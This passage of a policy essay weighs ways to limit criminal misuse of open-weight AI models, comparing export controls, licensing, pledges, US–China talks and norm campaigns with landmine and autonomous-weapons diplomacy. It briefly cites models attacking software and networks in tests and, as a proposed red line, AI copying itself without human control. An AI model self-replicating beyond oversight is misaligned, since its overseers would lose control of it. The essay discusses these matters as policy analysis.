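Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government also restored licence requirements for many countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it fears diversion there. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries.

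The rule may slow the training of new Chinese open-weight models, but it will do little to stop a criminal from using one that has already been released. A few dozen H200 chips have enough memory to hold a model the size of K3.1 Pro, and a gang that rented them through a front company would be far below the threshold. The rule also covers customers based on where they are headquartered, regardless of what they intend to do.

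Even the effect of export controls on training is uncertain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that earlier controls limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open-weight models, partly because developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips.

A January 2026 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, comes closer to checking individual users. It replaced the presumption of refusal for sales of H200 chips to China with a case-by-case review. In return, exporters must describe how the buyer checks its customers' identities. They must also list intended remote users in several countries, including China, Belarus and Cuba, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains. This resembles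 the paperwork governments require before they export rifles, and has the same weakness, because a buyer can lie.

### Export controls on the weights themselves

Even the 2025 rule on weights exempted open models. BIS's stated reason was that the benefits of free publication "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted by Gomes). By saying "currently", BIS left room to change the policy as models improved, but the government has since removed the category it would have used to do so.

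Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open release. The controls wouldn't cover domestic misuse either, because no export occurs when an American criminal downloads an American model. This is a strong objection if the aim is to limit access by non-state actors, since not all of them are foreign. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

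Checking users' identities can be hard even for a closed model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and "releasing" technology had usually meant handing over something like source code.

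Anthropic could at least switch its models off, but the developer of an open-weight model that received the same order could shut down only its own servers, and people could still use the copies they had already downloaded.

### Would licensing weights restrict free speech?

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would probably be challenged in court on free-speech grounds. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who calls free-speech questions the most important legal questions in AI. The appeals court that ruled on printable gun files in February 2026 refused to protect code automatically, so Gomes overstates the case law in writing that courts have consistently protected code as expression.

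The best precedent for publishers of model weights is an old encryption case. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused to let him share either. Lawfare recounts that Bernstein sued and won in a district court, which held that the program's source code was speech, as the paper was.

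Programmers read source code to learn how somebody solved a problem, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way. This difference may matter, because it suggests that publishing weights is more like handing over a machine. The opposite argument is that a language model produces language, so a government that blocks one because of what it might tell people is regulating information. Another Lawfare article warns legislators to be precise about which part of an AI system they are regulating, because American courts protect speech so strictly.

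Both arguments are plausible, and no ruling on gun files or encryption settles the matter. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, suggests that any licensing system should include free-speech protections whether or not weights are speech. In American law, such protections typically include narrow criteria, a quick decision and prompt access to a court. The government could meet these requirements with little difficulty if it had good evidence that a model was dangerous. An unpublished review framework would be much harder to defend.

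Free-speech objections are weaker against limits on chips, and identity checks for people who rent servers need not restrict what anyone publishes. This is another reason to control the hardware used to run models, though such controls would barely affect smaller models, which run on ordinary computers.

### Who would sign a pledge?

Some armed groups gave up mines at Geneva Call's urging because they wanted recognition. A good reputation can also bring AI companies things they want, such as customers, investors and permission to operate abroad. Hosting sites and the volunteer communities that alter models may care about their reputations too. These companies, sites and communities could promise to test models before release, filter out agreed subjects, or remove derived models built for crime.

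The Manhattan Institute proposes protection from antitrust law as a more concrete reward. American labs want this protection so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In return, a lab that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal aims to increase the supply of American open models, so it would limit access only if the evaluations were strict.

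A pledge about open weights would, in one respect, be easier to check than a pledge about mines. Rebels can keep monitors out of their territory, but anyone can download a published model and test whether it has a skill the developer promised to leave out. Outsiders still cannot see the training data. A company could also earn credit for openness by publishing a weak model under the name of a strong one, a practice a commenter on O'Brien's post calls "openwashing".

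Neither a pledge on open weights nor a licence will restrain criminals. Moonshot published Kimi K3 with restrictive terms, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but only users who fear a lawsuit have reason to follow them. A rebel group that gives up mines makes its own territory safer whatever other groups do, but a pledge on open weights works only if nearly all of the few companies that can train a leading model support it.

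### A common interest for the United States and China

The major powers agreed on rules for shoulder-fired missiles within about a year because the missiles threatened their own citizens. The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping powerful hacking tools and help with biological weapons away from criminals and terrorists.

Misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was reportedly one of three AI topics planned for the 2026 Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, along with autonomous weapons and unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Loke and Casper, who cite these reports in The Wire China, add that there has been no official confirmation. In September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). After talks in Shenzhen in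 November, Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

Loke and Casper propose starting with a working group of American and Chinese technical experts. They argue that open-weight models are a good subject for rivals to work on together because each side can inspect the other's models without having to trust anyone. Both governments already do some of this work. A think tank linked to the Chinese government has checked 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks, and American testers have examined DeepSeek's models.

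Common tests seem achievable, but common limits would be harder to achieve than they were for missiles. An exporter can sell missiles to an army and refuse to sell them to rebels, but a developer who publishes a model's weights makes them available to both. Keeping a dangerous model from terrorists would mean not publishing its weights, and most of the burden would fall on Chinese companies. Chinese officials also value open-weight models as a way to reduce the effect of American chip controls. They may suspect that a safety limit is meant to hold their companies back, and Loke and Casper acknowledge that both sides may be tempted to use safety standards against each other.

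Loke and Casper hope that the two governments will act before open-weight AI has a "Chernobyl Moment". The missile rules came only after the near miss at Mombasa, which suggests that acting that early will be difficult. However, a serious attack might well lead to an agreement quickly.

### Using the gap to prepare

Mine clearance protects people whether or not the army that laid the mines joins a treaty. Better defences against AI misuse likewise require no agreement with foreign developers and no knowledge of who has downloaded a model. Defenders can use closed models to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up.

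An American executive order of 2 June 2026 takes this approach. According to The Wire China, it combines voluntary testing of the riskiest models with orders to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Truth on the Market calls for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, likewise argue for preparing society as well as improving the models' safeguards.

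The Mine Ban Treaty also asks members that can afford it to help care for victims and return them to ordinary life. A similar programme for AI might pay for experts and spare equipment to get a hospital working again after a cyberattack. Like aid to mine victims, this would help regardless of how the attacker got the weapon, and it would not depend on the length of the gap.

A few months may be too short. The mine treaty gave its members ten years to clear their land, and many needed longer. An AI model may find a software flaw in minutes, but a small company may take months to install the patch. Publishing a patch can even help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. A commenter on O'Brien's post argues that defenders should have an advantage because models spot insecure code more easily than they build complete attacks, but adds that most attacks hit systems nobody is seriously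 trying to protect.

The objection holds for those systems but is too pessimistic about large ones. A few companies maintain the browsers and operating systems that most people use, and can often send repairs automatically. Developers could also lengthen the useful period by giving these companies access to a new closed model before releasing it publicly.

Biological threats leave much less room for this. A new vaccine or disease-monitoring network usually takes far longer than a few months to build, and governments can't distribute immunity overnight like a software update. They would have to start well before a closed model showed the dangerous ability, and in the meantime they have more reason to keep the knowledge out of published weights.

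## Whether a campaign could build a norm on AI without the major powers

Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so most controls on open weights depend on those two governments. Other countries could instead follow Canada's example on landmines and agree on a rule among themselves, hoping that stigma will influence everyone else. Campaigners have been trying this for autonomous weapons since 2013 and still have no treaty. Bans on AI tools made to produce sexual abuse images have been easier to pass, because almost nobody defends such tools.

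### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. For example, a drone might search an area and strike anything its software classifies as a tank. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, wants a binding treaty that keeps decisions about what to attack under human control and bans autonomous weapons that target people.

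Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that failed to ban mines in 1996. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft the elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote and revised the draft. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed that same month on a text defining the weapons.

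Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The first passed by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), and the latest by 164 to 6, according to the Assembly's record for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). But a government gives up nothing by voting for more talks. The 2025 resolution asks the Geneva experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* explains. The resolution also warns that the weapons could spread to non-state actors.

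The abstentions are better evidence of what governments fear. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* lists 15 countries that abstained in December 2024, including China, India, Israel and Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also abstained. They were already wary of a new limit on weapons while they still accepted the Mine Ban Treaty, which their defence ministers recommended leaving less than four months later.

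The United States has opposed even modest steps on military AI. In 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a UN resolution that arranged informal exchanges on the subject, while 167 states voted for it.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

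Most of the participants supported the proposal early in the week, but any country could block it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed:

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
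| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The conference adopted the last version. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

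Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and partly relies on what delegates said in the corridors. But the news reports agree about the result. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Almost the same number, 97, signed the Brussels declaration on landmines in June 1997, but those states had endorsed a comprehensive ban and expected to sign it within months, whereas some of the 98 are only open to negotiating.

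Supporters could still negotiate elsewhere. The General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the conference that drafted it. A group of governments could also hold its own negotiations, as the group led by Canada did on landmines. Austria, which wrote the first draft of the mine treaty, may be interested. On 30 November its parliament's foreign affairs committee unanimously backed a ban on autonomous weapons (APA-OTS, *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus*, 2026).

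### Why it has taken longer than landmines

The landmine campaign left the Geneva forum after one failed review conference, and the campaign against cluster munitions did the same ten years later. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two rounds of conferences, partly because the pandemic disrupted its work. The campaign has now been through a third. Staying keeps the countries that make the weapons in the negotiations, but they have used their place to weaken the text.

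Leaving the consensus forum would also be harder for the campaign against autonomous weapons because no major military power has changed sides. France and Britain gave the landmine ban much of its weight when they abandoned the American position in 1997. Kamnerdrat finds that the campaign against autonomous weapons has not persuaded any permanent member of the Security Council to give up the forum.

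Autonomous weapons are also harder to define than mines, which an inspector can recognise, because a software update can make an ordinary drone autonomous. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German researchers, argue that governments cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category and should instead require human control over critical steps such as choosing a target, as IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* summarises.

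The lawyer Natalie Nunn draws a similar lesson in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), concluding that narrow bans work best when they come early. Governments banned blinding laser weapons before armies had begun to rely on them, and the ban still allowed lasers for measuring distance. Governments agreed on rules for landmines only after armies had stockpiled the mines for decades, and some have now reversed course. But armies hardly wanted blinding lasers, which may explain that ban's success just as well as its timing does.

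Armies want autonomous drones because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, which is valuable in a war like Ukraine's. Activists told the Associated Press that such drones have already struck targets in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. If so, the time for an early ban is running out.

The campaign also made a questionable choice about its message. According to Kamnerdrat, its leaders pressed the roboticists in the coalition to drop arguments about arms races and global security and focus on protecting civilians. This message suited landmines better than a weapon that had so far hurt few people, and it alienated some of the experts.

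### Banning a purpose but not the technology

Most countries banned images of child sexual abuse long before AI could make them, so campaigners did not have to create a stigma. The difficulty was banning the tools for making these images without banning image generators in general.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, defines what it bans by its purpose. It contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition includes electronic information, so it can cover a file of model weights fine-tuned for this purpose. It does not cover the original general-purpose model, even though that model made the crime possible.

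A rule based on purpose has the same weakness as the words "primarily designed" in the 1996 rules on mines. A seller can always claim that a tool is for something else. That claim is less convincing for a model trained on abuse images or advertised on a forum where people trade them.

The law on these images also made it risky to test ordinary models, because a tester who got one to produce an abuse image would have committed a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child protection groups run such tests. Any norm that depends on testing for illegal or dangerous output would need a similar exception.

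American law on non-consensual nude images of adults has focused on the people who publish them. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not ban the tools used to make the images. San Francisco's city attorney had already targeted some of these tools in August 2024 by suing the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

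A rule about specialised tools can do little about a general-purpose one such as Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women at users' request, though nobody had built it for that purpose. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and its developer restricted the image feature. Neither country has a leading AI developer, yet they put real pressure on an American company. They could do so because Grok was a service that both they and the company could switch off. Blocking a website would not stop people from using an open-weight image model already on their computers.

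A country can therefore ban a stigmatised use while the technology stays legal. Such a ban gives police a reason to arrest people who make or sell the tools, and hosting sites a reason to delete them. It does not remove the base models, and anyone with the skill can adapt one again in private. There is no good evidence yet on whether these laws have reduced the number of images.

### The call for red lines

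A much broader campaign began on 22 September 2025, when the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals.

The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. It lets governments choose these red lines, though its organisers suggested examples such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without human control. This made the call easy to sign. The landmine campaign made one specific demand, so a government that agreed knew what it would have to give up.

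Governments have not done what the call asked. A month before the launch, the General Assembly had set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, but neither can make binding rules. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump and Xi discussed "joint guardrails" in November but have not specified them.

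A deadline alone puts little pressure on anyone. When Canada set a similar deadline for the mine treaty, governments also had a draft text and a series of meetings at which to negotiate it.

### What 128 arms control agreements provide for

A new norm also needs some way to find out who is breaking it, and most arms control has been weak on this. In April 2026 about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals spent two days working with treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. One team, Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

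- An independent body can verify what members do.
- Members report on themselves, but nobody verifies the reports.
- Members can raise concerns with one another, without a binding procedure.
- There is no oversight.

The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, a later one that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

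These numbers describe the terms of agreements. The team did not measure whether governments complied, so the numbers cannot show that a rule without inspectors fails. For example, the 1899 ban on expanding bullets had no verification, but states largely observed it. Counting each agreement once also gives a minor pact between two countries the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues attribute the end of new verification treaties to a loss of trust, which is plausible, but a count cannot establish it.

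One proposal for autonomous weapons is to copy the process that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The governments in that process agreed on the goal before they started, gave themselves two years, allowed votes, and included campaign groups. The proposal's proponents accept that the largest military powers would not be bound at first, but expect the standard to spread.

A norm on open weights would need fewer inspectors than a norm on autonomous weapons, because the release of a model's weights is public and anyone with enough computing power can then test the model. An army, by contrast, can hide what its drones' software does.

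### A norm against dangerous releases

A group of governments could agree that nobody should publish the weights of a model that scores above a set level in tests of dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer networks or helping to make a virus. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) write that a norm spreads more easily if important countries find it acceptable, if others can verify compliance and if somebody can enforce it. Compliance with a norm against dangerous releases would be fairly easy to verify. The other two conditions would be harder to meet, as would some of the conditions that helped the landmine ban.

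Landmine campaigners could introduce delegates to people who had lost a leg. Abuse images made with open-weight models also have real victims, but most other evidence against these models comes from tests. If a hospital lost its records in a cyberattack and patients died, the public would see the victims, but investigators might never find out which model the attackers had used.

A rule on AI models would also be less clear than the landmine treaty's "never under any circumstances". Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten runs. A rule could forbid models that succeed once in ten runs or five times in ten, but either number would be hard to defend. A model's score would depend on how many attempts the testers allowed and how well they set it up, and users could raise the score later by fine-tuning. Only a laboratory could determine whether a release had broken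 the rule. A limited rule for biology, where there is less lawful use to protect, might be easier to explain.

Many of the countries that made the landmine ban strict benefit from free AI models, so they would have reasons to oppose a ban on them. They might accept a limit that left most models free, particularly if developers of closed models offered them cheap access to the restricted ones. China would probably object too, since the rule would mostly affect Chinese releases.

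A coalition without the producing countries would have some leverage, mainly over companies. Moonshot gives its weights away but sells access to its models, so it could lose paying customers if member governments barred their companies from buying from developers that broke the rule. The coalition could also order hosting sites and cloud companies to refuse a listed model on its territory. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so a customer could easily rent servers there. The model could also remain available on hosting sites outside the coalition, since Hugging Face is an American company and Chinese developers can use sites at home.

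These measures would work best against businesses, which have licences and reputations to protect. A criminal group would only lose some convenience.

### Should middle powers act first?

Those who want other countries to go ahead without the major powers argue that waiting for consensus lets the least willing government control the result. The talks on autonomous weapons support this argument. After twelve years of talks, Russia could still remove the word "negotiate" despite a clear majority on the other side. Løvold concludes that serious governments will have to look outside those talks.

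They can also argue that a coalition's work would be ready if the major powers suddenly wanted rules, as they did for shoulder-fired missiles after the Mombasa attack. After a serious attack with an open-weight model, governments would want tests and a threshold they could adopt quickly, but these take years to develop. China is already considering security reviews for its most advanced open models and might use a credible foreign test without joining an agreement.

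Opponents reply that the norm would bind only the cautious. If the French company Mistral withheld a model while a Chinese competitor published one just as dangerous, the public would be no safer and Mistral would lose users to a less careful developer. Some governments might also join for the prestige and change nothing, which Sweijs and Romansky call "norm signalling". Even a strong norm can weaken when following it puts members at a disadvantage, as the withdrawals from the landmine ban showed.

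The comparison with those withdrawals is only partly fair. Estonia thought it might lose territory in a war if it kept the mine ban, whereas a country that kept dangerous weights private would mainly risk losing some business, because its armed forces could still use the model. Governments could therefore stay in such an agreement under much more pressure than the Baltic states could withstand.

But the opponents are right that restraint by countries with few leading developers would prevent very few dangerous releases. The case for acting first rests on the tests and on duties for companies that host models, which do some good even while the main producers stay out. A coalition could not fulfill a promise to keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands.
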